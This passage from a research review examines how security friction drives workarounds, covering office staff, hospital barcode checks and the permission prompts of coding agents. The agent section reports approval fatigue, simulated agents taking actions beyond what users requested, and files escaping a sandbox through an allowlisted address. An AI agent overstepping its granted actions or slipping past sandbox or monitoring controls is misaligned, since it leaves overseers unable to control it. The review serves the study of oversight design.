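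Minutes are a crude measure of the burden of following security rules. Sasse's lecture slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, put more weight on the burden people perceive than on what could be measured. The thesis adds social burdens, drawn from earlier work on passwords. An employee who refuses to lend a login may lose a colleague's trust or look paranoid, even though refusing takes no time. In *Fixing Security Together*, Kirlappos and Sasse (2015) later analysed 208 interviews from two multinationals and identified trust between employees as one of two trust relationships there.

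The idea of a limited budget for effort fits poorly when workers cannot comply. If approval arrives only after the deadline, freeing up 5 minutes elsewhere will not help, because the worker has effort to spare but no way to meet the deadline within the rules. An employer that treats every violation as a sign of overload could cut several controls and still leave in place the one that workers cannot follow.

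### Whether anyone has measured the limit

None of this group's work gives a figure for the point at which employees stop complying. Sasse's slides give examples only of the time security demanded, such as 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Logging in alone would take two and a half hours in a five-day week, well above the invented worker's 20 minutes. The slides describe laboratory studies of perceived effort as still under way.

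Without a separate measure of the limit, the idea of a budget risks explaining any behaviour, because one can always say the load was too high when an employee breaks a rule and low enough when they comply. The 118 interviews do not settle whether employees have such a budget, because most of the accounts would look the same if people judged each control on its own. For example, a four-month wait is enough to explain why someone borrows a login, whatever other rules demand of them.

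The claim that the burdens of separate controls add up is easier to test. A company could introduce a demanding new control in only some teams, then check whether those teams became worse at following an older, unrelated rule. If they did, and the drop was largest among people who already had the most security work, that would support the idea of a shared budget. Interviews cannot provide this comparison, and statistical studies of friction do not test quite the same claim if they look at one control at a time.

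People over their limit may also avoid the work a control applies to, instead of bypassing the control. Sasse lists employees who stop answering email from home, refuse a company laptop or avoid working with outside organisations. None of them breaks a rule, so a company that counted only violations would miss some of the work lost to its controls.

The group's later work improved the measurement of attitudes more than of load. *Productive Security* (Beautement, Becker and colleagues, 2016) turned interview material into scenario surveys that a company can give to large numbers of staff. The surveys revealed important differences between groups of employees, and the partner company used the results to set policy. Such surveys help find where a rule causes trouble, but they record choices in a scenario rather than actual behaviour. In 2024, *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security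 Team* reported that studies quantifying the cost of unusable security were still rare.

### The same questions at a second company

Volunteers from one company are limited evidence for a general theory. The first people to answer a newsletter may be unusually interested in security, or unusually annoyed by it, and the security chief's endorsement may have deterred employees with the most to hide. The company's slow network and awkward access system could also explain much of what the volunteers said.

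Kirlappos's thesis addresses the second of these problems by repeating the study at another company, with 82 interviews. Of the interviewees, 67 (82%) said they devised their own security solutions, and 64 shared files by email or through outside services such as Dropbox because the official system was difficult to set up. One considered Dropbox "secure enough" as long as only colleagues' accounts had access. *"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015) reports further substitutes from a different organisation. So shadow security was not unique to the energy company. But both sets of interviewees were volunteers, and the same research group interpreted their answers, so the repeat does less to rule out bias in who came forward or how the researchers coded the answers.

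The second company had also made some controls easier to use. Forty-three interviewees said that quick access to systems reduced the need to share passwords, and 38 said that the company's password manager, which stores passwords, reduced the need to write them down. These are the employees' own judgements, and the two companies differed in other ways, but the answers fit the view that people had been borrowing logins because access was slow.

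The improvements also had gaps. The password manager did not work with every system, so 52 people wrote passwords down and protected the list themselves. Remote access was good, unlike at the energy company, which gave staff less reason to keep local copies. But the multinational gave them too little network storage, so they backed up their work on personal drives, some of which were unencrypted.

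## Does friction predict rule-breaking? A diary study and the pooled research

The interviews at the energy company showed how employees got round controls that slowed them down, but not whether the same person breaks more rules when the burden grows. *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress* (Posey and Shoss, 2022) describes a diary study that tested this during the Covid-19 pandemic. Employees reported more violations after security demands on them had been heavier than usual. Surveys that compare different employees also link rule-breaking to the burden of complying, but more strongly to people's attitudes to the rules.

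### Ten workdays at home

The 333 participants worked from home in a wide range of industries. On each of ten workdays, they reported how stressed they were and whether they had followed their employer's security rules. Over the ten days, 67% broke a rule at least once, and on average people failed to comply on about one job task in 20.

A minority of the group may account for many of these violations. If every task had carried the same independent 5% risk, someone who did ten tasks a day would have had less than a 1% chance of finishing the study without a violation, yet a third of the participants reported none. That chance depends on what people counted as a task, and would be 36% at two tasks a day. Some participants may also have been less willing to admit violations. But workers probably did differ a good deal in how often they broke rules, or at least in how often they reported doing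 so, so comparisons between workers are risky.

In 85% of the cases in which people knowingly broke a rule, they did so to do their own job better, to get something they needed, or to help other people with their work. Helping a coworker accounted for about 18% of violations, and a wish to do harm for 3%. The 3% is probably too low, because few people would confess to malice, but even 15% would be far below the share for work-related reasons.

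However, the 85% does not measure the effect of friction. A clerk who uses a personal chatbot because it writes better letters is trying to do the job better, even if no control got in the way. Posey and Shoss also point out that the diaries could not capture breaches people didn't know they had committed, so ignorance of the rules may be more common than these answers suggest.

### Each worker against their own usual day

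Some people cut corners everywhere, and they may also complain more about rules. A survey that compares people could therefore find that those who complain about security break more rules, even if the burden of security made no difference. The diary study deals with this by comparing each worker with their own usual level.

Suppose that two workers, Ana and Ben, rate the demands of security each day on a scale from 1 to 5.

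| Worker | Usual rating | Rating on Tuesday | Difference from usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Ben's rating on Tuesday is higher than Ana's, but only Ana is having a heavier day than usual. The analysis tests whether she also breaks more rules than usual that day. Ben may be careless by nature, but he is just as careless on the other nine days, so subtracting his average removes the effect of his carelessness. Stable personality therefore cannot explain a result of this kind.

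People reported more violations after security placed more competing demands on them than usual. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. According to Posey and Shoss, people were more likely to break procedures when they worried that following them would hinder productivity, take extra time or energy, or force them to do their jobs differently. These worries are close to what friction means, but they reflect how burdensome a control felt rather than how many minutes it took.

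The evidence linking concern about monitoring and loss of privacy to violations fell just short of statistical significance. Family life interfering with work was also associated with more violations, but work interfering with family life showed no clear relationship. Sharing devices with others at home seemed, if anything, to weaken the effect of stress, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

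Posey and Shoss also ran a second analysis, using a random intercept cross-lagged panel model. This method separates each person's stable level from their daily ups and downs, then tests whether a rise in one measure predicts a later change in the other. The findings on security demands and monitoring held up. Family interference was still significantly associated with violations, but more interference now went with fewer violations. Their article for managers lists family demands among the stresses that lead to breaches, but that advice has much weaker support than the advice about security demands. The second analysis also suggested that device sharing and stress-related growth (the sense of having gained something from a hard time) may have changed how strongly stress affected people.

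Comparing people with themselves does not remove causes that change from day to day. On a deadline day, an encrypted file transfer that always takes four minutes may feel like more of a burden, and the worker also has more reason to skip it. The diary would then show a rise in demands followed by a violation, even though the control had not changed. Bad moods could have a similar effect, because the same person reported both the demands and the violations. With up to 3,330 daily reports, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so an employer cannot work out from significance alone how many violations a lighter control would prevent.

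### How cost ranks against attitudes and norms

Most research on security compliance measures many people once. A meta-analysis combines such studies into one estimate, which is more reliable than any single study's if they measured much the same thing. Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy (2017), in *Seeing the forest and the trees*, pooled 25 studies of whether employees comply with security policies. They sorted 105 factors from those studies into 17 categories and averaged each category's correlation with compliance, giving more weight to larger samples and correcting for imprecise questionnaires. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A minus sign means that more of one thing goes with less of the other.

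The table gives some of the categories. The last two columns separate studies of security policy in general from studies of a specific rule, such as one on backups or virus scans. A dash means there were too few studies to compare.

| Predictor | Results pooled | All studies | General policy | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to complying | 8 | 0.571 | – | – |
| Personal norms and ethics | 3 | 0.543 | – | – |
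| Belief that others expect compliance | 10 | 0.536 | 0.631 | 0.198 |
| Certainty of detection | 7 | 0.411 | 0.452 | 0.259 |
| Belief that the measure works | 8 | 0.398 | 0.322 | 0.463 |
| Cost of complying | 6 | −0.331 | −0.317 | −0.371 |
| Expectation of punishment | 3 | 0.325 | – | – |
| Severity of punishment | 6 | 0.111 | 0.286 | 0.044 |
| Rewards | 6 | 0.048 | 0.084 | −0.148 |

Cost is clearly a weaker predictor than attitude or norms across all the studies. It ranks twelfth of 17 categories, but the exact rank means little because the correlations for the eighth to fourteenth categories differ in size by only about 0.06. Ease of use, which is close to the reverse of friction, has a correlation of similar size, at 0.360. The individual results for cost varied by more than chance would explain, so −0.331 may be an average of workplaces where cost matters a lot and others where it hardly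 matters.

The order changes for specific rules. The correlation for what other people expect falls from 0.631 to 0.198, while the correlation for the "cost" category stays about the same. Of the nine categories with enough studies to compare, only the belief that the measure works correlates more strongly than cost with following a specific rule. A ban on personal chatbot accounts or an approval form for agents is a specific rule, so these figures are probably more relevant to AI. They are also less reliable, because they split the six results for cost into two even smaller groups, and they leave out attitude.

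Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot expanded the pool to 95 papers and 401 factors in a second *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2019). They also ran a relative weight analysis, which estimates how much each predictor contributes when several overlap. Overall, they concluded that much of the field had chosen its theories poorly, which is a reason not to treat any ranking of these categories as final.

Two other syntheses also found a modest role for cost or none. *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security* examined 14 factors and found a medium effect for attitude (reliably at least 0.3). Cost had a weak effect (reliably at least 0.1), but so did social norms and the certainty and severity of sanctions. Attitude therefore ranks above cost in both rankings, but norms do so in only one. *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature*, by Mou, Cohen and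 colleagues, pooled 92 studies and found no support for cost as a predictor of people's intentions. The theory holds that people protect themselves according to how serious and likely a threat seems, whether the protection works, whether they can manage it, and what it costs them.

### Why the cost of complying looks weak

Friction may lead to rule-breaking by changing employees' attitudes. An employee who loses an hour a week to a clumsy approval system may come to think the whole policy is pointless and stop following it. If a researcher holds attitude constant, most of the effect of friction disappears from the results, even though friction started the process.

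The arithmetic is simple. Let *r*₁ be the correlation between cost and compliance, *r*₂ the one between attitude and compliance, and *r*₃ the one between cost and attitude. The effect of cost with attitude held constant is

(*r*₁ − *r*₂ × *r*₃) / (1 − *r*₃²).

The pooled figures for *r*₁ and *r*₂ are about −0.33 and 0.57. If *r*₃ were −0.4, an invented value, the remaining effect of the burden of complying would be only −0.12. At −0.58 it would be almost zero. Even then, a less burdensome control could improve compliance by improving attitudes. Attitudes could also affect how burdensome a policy seems, since people who dislike it may exaggerate the burden, and a single survey cannot show which came first.

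This overlap might help explain why Mou and colleagues found no support for cost. They estimated its effect alongside those of the theory's other parts, including people's confidence that they can carry out a protective measure. Someone who struggles with encryption will probably report both low confidence and high cost, so some of the effect of cost may be counted as an effect of confidence.

Another problem is that most of these studies measured intentions. Of the 25 studies in the 2017 pool, 21 measured whether people planned to comply and only five measured whether they did (one measured both). Even those five relied on self-reports, using statements such as "I comply with the policy". A clerk who fills in a survey on a quiet afternoon can sincerely intend to wait for approval before using a new AI tool, but waiting becomes harder a month later, when a supplier wants an answer within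 the hour.

Better measures of behaviour would not necessarily show cost to be a stronger predictor. Cram and colleagues had too few studies of cost to compare its correlations with intention and behaviour. People's confidence in their own ability had a correlation of 0.439 with intended compliance and 0.276 with reported compliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mou and colleagues found that intentions and behaviour were most closely related in workplaces and in studies of compliance, so intentions still provide some evidence about behaviour. The 2017 pool excluded studies of misuse and other rule-breaking, so a diary of violations would not have qualified for it.

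A correlation can also miss the effect of a burden that everyone shares. For example, all 200 employees of a firm might face a three-week wait for approval of an AI tool, and 80 of them might use personal accounts because of the wait. If all 200 rate the wait as equally burdensome, their ratings cannot distinguish the 80 from the rest and so show no correlation with rule-breaking. Shortening the wait could still stop most of the violations. To detect this effect, a researcher would have to compare firms with different waits, or follow one firm before and after its wait changes.

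### Excuses that people make to themselves

Criminologists use the term neutralisation for the excuses that let people break a rule without feeling they have done wrong. TU Darmstadt's *Fridays bring the frivolity* gives two typical examples from offices, "Nothing will happen" and the claim that the IT specialists don't follow the rules either. On this account, friction alone is not enough to make someone break a rule. If two employees faced the same slow file transfer, the one with a ready excuse would send the file by personal email.

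Friction and excuses are hard to separate. Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance write that people use rationalisations to disregard rules, and also that the number of passwords people need keeps growing. An employee who says "nobody could remember all these" is making an excuse, but may also be right. Similarly, an employee who says they use unapproved AI tools because there is no approved one could be making an excuse or describing the workplace accurately.

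Friction may also give employees an excuse for breaking rules. In an interview with the University of Delaware's news service, UDaily (2014), John D'Arcy discussed "security-related overload", the idea that too much security can itself cause stress. He had studied it with Tejaswini Herath and Shoss, who later became one of the diary researchers. Overloaded employees can blame their employer for the breach, and can do so more easily when the overload is real.

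A trial could separate the two explanations by challenging the belief that nothing will happen while leaving the control unchanged. A company might show some teams what happened after a colleague's harmless-looking upload, without making the approved tool any faster. If violations fell in those teams, the belief was probably contributing to them; otherwise, the company would have more reason to look at the tool.

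### Fear of punishment

According to deterrence theory, people decide whether to break a rule by weighing how likely they are to be caught and how severely they would be punished. In the 2017 pool, certainty of detection had a correlation of 0.411 with compliance, while severity of punishment had a correlation of only 0.111. For specific rules, severity had almost no relationship with compliance. Harsher penalties alone are therefore unlikely to do much to reduce the use of unapproved AI.

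Expecting punishment (0.325) predicts compliance about as well as the burden of complying does (−0.331), so the pooled figures don't favor either threats or easier controls. These correlations may also overstate the effect of deterrence. Conscientious employees pay more attention to security announcements, which may lead them to believe that detection is likely, but that belief may have little effect on what they do.

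The evidence on sanctions is also mixed. Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, argue that the results depend heavily on the setting and the research methods. More recently, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls on Employee Information Security*, pooled 183 studies to compare formal controls with informal ones, meaning group norms and self-control. Informal controls were generally more effective and their influence was fairly stable, while the effect of formal controls varied with national culture, how specific the policy was, and how researchers had measured behaviour.

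Liu and colleagues also found that formal controls work partly by shaping informal ones. A disciplinary warning for uploading customer data may matter less as a threat than as a sign that the company takes such data seriously. If so, making exceptions for leaders would weaken the rule, because penalizing only junior staff does little to show that it matters.

Displacement to personal devices weakens deterrence further. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the severity of the penalty. Suppose the chance is 50% on a work laptop and 2% on a personal phone. The employer would have to make the penalty 25 times as severe to keep the same expected penalty after someone switches to the phone, and severity is less closely related to compliance than the chance of being caught.

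### Resentment of monitoring and restrictions

People sometimes resist a restriction because it takes away a choice, even when obeying would take almost no time or effort. Psychologists call this reactance. An employer can reduce friction by making a control faster, but that will not help if staff object to the control itself.

The diary study's finding on monitoring fits this explanation only loosely. Violations tended to follow days when people felt more watched than usual, and this result held in the second analysis. Posey and Shoss suggest surveillance that seemed reasonable in an office might feel intrusive at home. But they measured how watched people felt, not how much they were monitored. Someone who already planned to break a rule might also worry more about being seen.

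This can be true even though, in the pooled research, people who think detection is certain comply more. An employee may follow a rule because they believe the company would notice an upload of customer data, without feeling that the company is intruding. Monitoring can make employees feel both more likely to be caught and more intruded upon, and its overall effect depends on which feeling is stronger. The diary study and the pooled surveys do not show which is stronger, because the diary study follows changes within people and the surveys compare people with each other.

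Evidence that new AI restrictions provoke defiance is even weaker. In the Melbourne survey, employees under an AI ban reported more uploads of sensitive files. Resentment is another possible reason, but the survey cannot separate it from the others. Blocking a chatbot that a team has never used would be a cleaner test. The block would add no friction to the team's work, so if its members started using other forbidden tools more often, resentment would be the more likely cause.

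### When friction matters, and to whom

The pooled correlation for cost is too weak to identify likely rule-breakers reliably. If ratings followed a normal distribution, about 61% of employees who rated the cost of compliance below the median would comply more than the median, compared with 50% by chance. For employees with a more favourable attitude than the median, the figure would be about 69%. An employer who used complaints about friction to predict rule-breaking would wrongly flag many people who follow the rules.

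The evidence is more promising as a guide to timing, but the pattern varies from person to person. TU Darmstadt describes a study by Cram, D'Arcy and Alexander Benlian in which 108 office workers answered questions every Monday, Wednesday and Friday for four weeks, giving 1,296 observations. For some of them, the tendency to disregard security rules rose towards the end of the working day and as the week went on. A virus warning takes as long to read on Friday afternoon as on Monday morning, so the change is presumably in the person's energy or patience. Averaging across all 108 workers would understate the change in those who tire and wrongly suggest that the others change too.

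Following people over time can also overturn what a single survey suggests. *Now and Later?*, a study of cybersecurity fatigue from the 59th Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, surveyed the same people three times over seven months. Four relationships were significant when comparing different people in the first survey, but only two were significant when tracking changes within each person across all three. Surveys months apart could easily miss fatigue that comes and goes within a week, so the other two relationships may still exist over shorter periods. Even so, employers should not assume that the pooled correlation of −0.331 shows how much one person's compliance would improve if a control took less effort.

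People's reasons also change as they gain experience. *Toward a Theory of Information Systems Security Behaviors of Organizational Employees* reports that employees' explanations for how they chose passwords, locked computers and used USB sticks shifted as they tried to balance contradictory demands. New experiences and outside events could prompt them to reconsider. A clerk might accept an approval form for AI agents in its first month, then avoid it after it delays an urgent payment. A company that tests the form only with volunteers in a quiet month will probably underestimate how often people go around it.

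## Safeguards that interrupt each action: hospital barcodes and coding agents

Nurses scan barcodes before giving a medicine, and programmers answer permission prompts while a coding agent works. Both safeguards interrupt a task at every step. Surveys and diaries depend on what people choose to report, but these safeguards automatically record how people respond. Hospitals have used barcode checks for more than 20 years, long enough for researchers to test whether a safeguard still prevents mistakes when many of its users work around it.

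### Barcode checks at five hospitals

Hospitals use barcodes to confirm that the right patient gets the right drug, in the right dose, by the right route and at the right time. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares them with the order. If something does not match, an alert sounds or appears on the screen. The nurse can then correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason.

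Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied one hospital in the American Midwest and four on the East Coast between 2003 and 2006. They combined several methods because errors and rule-breaking are sensitive subjects. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed 29 nurses as well as pharmacists and managers, and sat in on staff meetings. They also analysed a month of override records from the East Coast hospitals. At the Midwestern hospital, a team of clinicians, engineers and managers listed 202 ways giving a medicine could go wrong, 92 of them related to the barcode system.

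The study found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses left out steps, did them in the wrong order, or added extra ones. Most workarounds had many possible causes. For example, the researchers linked giving a medicine without scanning it to 19 of the 31. The causes included chewed wristbands, dead batteries, carts too big for the patient's room, and barcodes covered by labels reminding staff to scan them.

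### One nurse and a sleeping patient

A nurse might have to give a sleeping patient 40 mg of a drug. Koppel and colleagues recorded all the obstacles in this example, though not all in the same medication round.

The nurse scans a staff badge, fetches the medicine and checks its label against the order. The pharmacy has sent two 20 mg tablets, but the system accepts only the barcode of a single 40 mg tablet. The dose is correct, so the nurse overrides the alert and types in the reason.

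Next, the nurse has to scan the wristband. The computer is on a cart that doesn't fit through the door, and the patient's arm is under a blanket. To follow the procedure, the nurse would have to take the scanner to the bedside and probably wake the patient. But a colleague has stuck a copy of the patient's barcode to the cart, so the nurse scans that. The computer finds a match and prompts the nurse to record the dose as given, although the patient hasn't swallowed anything yet. The nurse records it, then takes the tablets into the room.

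If the nurse is in the right room, the patient gets the right medicine and isn't woken for the scan. But the computer has compared the order with a sticker on a cart, so it would not alert a nurse who had walked into the wrong room. The records would look the same either way. They would show the harmless override for the two tablets, but they would list the more dangerous shortcut as a correct scan.

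### A month of overrides

In December 2005, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals overrode the barcode system for 10.3% of the 307,698 medicines in the analysis. They overrode the patient check 4.2% of the time. These rates don't measure workarounds, because the log records scanning a copy of a patient's wristband as compliance. It also records an override when a torn barcode leaves the nurse no other way to give a medicine the patient needs.

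The reason nurses gave most often for overriding a medicine check was that the barcode would not scan (24,620 entries, without further explanation). In another 5,062 entries, they cited a missing or unreadable barcode. For patient checks, the main reason was a missing or unreadable wristband. Nurses wrote that scanning was slower or harder than other methods for only 35 medicine overrides and 12 patient overrides. Yet Koppel and colleagues linked slow or difficult scanning to 14 of the 15 types of workaround.

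The log and the observations may differ because nurses have to justify an override, and "would not scan" is a safer reason to give than "took too long". Nurses can also avoid a slow step without an override, as with the copied wristband. Still, the observers saw plenty of equipment that did not work. In the energy company study's terms, many overrides seem to have happened because compliance was impossible, while many of the workarounds that left no trace seem to have happened because it was too burdensome.

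The nurses knew researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful. The study did not measure which workarounds led to errors or how often patients were harmed.

### Fewer errors in spite of the workarounds

Workarounds remained common in later studies. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* draws on disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7% of almost 6,000 administrations, according to a column by Patient Safety Solutions. Another Patient Safety Solutions column, *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), describes a Norwegian study of 44 nurses giving 884 medicines, in which more than half of the observations included a departure from policy. In a more recent study, *I know I shouldn't but …*, nurses still left the computer in the corridor and memorised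 what to give.

Barcode systems still seem to reduce errors. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* cites four systematic reviews, which suggest that the systems may reduce errors of dose, drug, patient and route but have little effect on errors of timing. The results vary considerably between studies. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* reports that error rates fall by up to 54%, so a typical hospital should expect a smaller reduction.

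These findings are compatible because a workaround often disables only part of the check. A nurse who scans a copied wristband will still get an alert after scanning the wrong medicine. Over a year, staff at the East Coast hospitals apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 alerts, or nearly four for every 1,000 times they gave a medicine or identified a patient. So a high rate of workarounds does not prove that a safeguard is useless, though hospitals might prevent more errors if the check fitted the work better.

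### How often programmers approve what an agent asks

A coding agent writes and runs software on the programmer's computer. Many agents ask for permission before an action that could do damage, such as deleting files. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before making changes or running most commands. The company warned that constant clicking could lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

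Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August 2026. These rates alone do not prove that users were careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the August report, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

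The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between people, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts.

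Independent researchers have found similar habits by asking programmers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Neither sample was representative, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

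### What an approval is worth

The effort that prompts demand depends on how rare dangerous commands are and how often users catch them. If *p* is the share of prompts that involve a dangerous command, and *c* is the share of those that the user rejects, then the number of prompts a user answers for each dangerous command caught is

1 / (*p* × *c*).

Nobody has published a reliable value for *p*, so the table uses an assumed rate of one dangerous prompt in 1,000. The time to answer each prompt, five seconds, is also an assumption. All the catch rates except the perfect reviewer's come from Anthropic's experiment.

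| Reviewer | Share of dangerous commands caught | Prompts answered per catch | Time spent per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 1,000 | 1.4 hours |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | About 5,900 | 8 hours |
| Average tester | 13.6% | About 7,400 | 10 hours |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 20,000 | 28 hours |

An approval also provides little evidence that a command is safe. With a 97% approval rate, users would approve 970 of the 1,000 prompts, and there is an 86.4% chance that the dangerous one would be among them. The risk that an approved command is dangerous is therefore 0.864 in 970, or about 1 in 1,120, compared with 1 in 1,000 before review. A security team that treated a log of approvals as proof of human oversight would be relying on a check that reduced the risk only slightly.

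With barcode scanning, the nurse scans and the computer checks for a mismatch, sounding an alert only when it finds one. A coding agent's permission prompt interrupts the programmer whether or not the action is dangerous, and the programmer has to spot any danger.

### Why people stop reading

Repetition is one cause. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, code review gives people longer to think than an approval prompt does.

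Many prompts also give the user too little information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. A short command can start a long script whose contents the prompt does not show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31.

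People are more willing to object when they have something to evaluate. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Reading a plan takes more effort than reading a one-line command, so effort alone doesn't explain why people approve so many commands. However, users may reject many plans because of taste rather than safety.

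Ignorance of the risks is a weaker explanation. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Among developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved actions without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, but this difference was not significant. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes did look more closely at some kinds of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

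Prompting people less often does not necessarily make their answers more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second had an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The results imply that about 40% of the excessive actions went ahead in the group that approved each action, 46% in the group with the automatic reviewer and 60% in the group that set rules.

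The third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked fewer of the excessive actions. For 114 of their 140 rules, participants had chosen "ask" instead of "allow" or "never", which put off the decision until the agent tried to act. They then approved most of the excessive actions. The people asked to approve each action did much better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because excessive actions were common and the prompts described them in plain language.

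### Removing a check and moving it

Some programmers avoid the interruptions by letting the agent act without asking. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions began with approval prompts off. Turning them off breaks a workplace rule only if the employer requires manual approval, because automatic approval is a feature of the product. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that prompts defeated the point of being faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

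Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. They seem to have replaced some advance approval with supervision. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's research, adds that part of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing the default settings to suit preferences they already had, so the figures do not show that fatigue caused all of it.

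Turning off the prompts removes a check unless something else can still stop a harmful action. A sandbox can do this by letting the agent work freely in a closed area of the computer while the operating system restricts its access to other files and the network. The programmer no longer has to approve every edit inside the project folder, but the agent still needs permission to go outside the sandbox.

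Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company, which makes a rival coding tool, chose a sandbox over extremely detailed lists of permitted commands. Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). These percentages come from different products and measure different things, so they do not show which sandbox is better.

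In the earlier example, an 84% cut would leave 160 of the 1,000 prompts. If the dangerous command were still among them and users were no more attentive than before, they would answer about 1,200 prompts for each dangerous command they caught, instead of 7,400. This would be a real improvement only if the other 840 actions were safe to allow inside the sandbox.

That depends on where the boundary is. An agent can still damage the files inside it, and Anthropic describes a case in which files could leave a sandbox through an internet address on its approved list. Companies using another Anthropic product also found that isolation prevented their own security software from monitoring the agent.

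An automatic reviewer is a program that checks the agent's actions in place of the programmer. In Anthropic's experiment, its reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. In an earlier evaluation, the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that several automatic reviewers that judged commands from text alone prevented little more harm than having no approval step.

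Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users had chosen their own settings, and another AI model graded the harm, so automatic review may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic acknowledged that automatic review could be worse for someone who actually checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

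Hospitals can move work away from the bedside in a similar way. If the pharmacy sends the exact dose with a readable barcode, the nurse has fewer alerts to override. A smaller cart lets the nurse scan the patient's own wristband without leaving the computer in the corridor. One hospital group in Koppel and colleagues' study replaced the batteries in all its machines, and continuing changes to equipment and policy reduced several workarounds. The researchers advised designers to make the official procedure less trouble than the workaround in nearly every case.

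## When the employer supplies a tool: Danish workplaces and company network records

Giving staff an approved chatbot they can open straight away is an obvious way to make AI rules easier to follow than to break. In a large Danish survey, workers whose employers supported AI used it much more, but the survey did not measure how much of that use was unapproved. Records from Netskope, a company that sells network security, give a better indication because they separate personal accounts from managed ones. On its customers' networks, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell sharply in a year, but the number of people using personal accounts probably rose.

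### What Danish employers did

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, such as office clerks, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 people (22% of those invited) from 7,000 workplaces completed the survey in late 2024. The researchers offered randomly chosen people a bigger prize for taking part. This raised the response rate but barely changed the answers about AI use, so reluctance to answer surveys probably did not distort the results much.

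Workers reported whether their employer encouraged chatbot use, had its own chatbot, or had trained them. The estimates below adjust for occupation, age, sex and experience.

| What the employer did | Workers who had ever used a chatbot at work | Workers who used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% | 7% |
| Supplied a chatbot only | 57% | About 8% |
| Trained staff only | 69% | About 9% |
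| Encouraged use only | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

Supplying a chatbot without other measures was associated with the smallest increase in use. The share of employees who had ever used one was 16 percentage points higher, but the share who used one daily was less than 1 point higher, which could be due to chance. Where employers already encouraged AI use, the share who had ever used a chatbot was less than 3 points higher if the company also supplied one.

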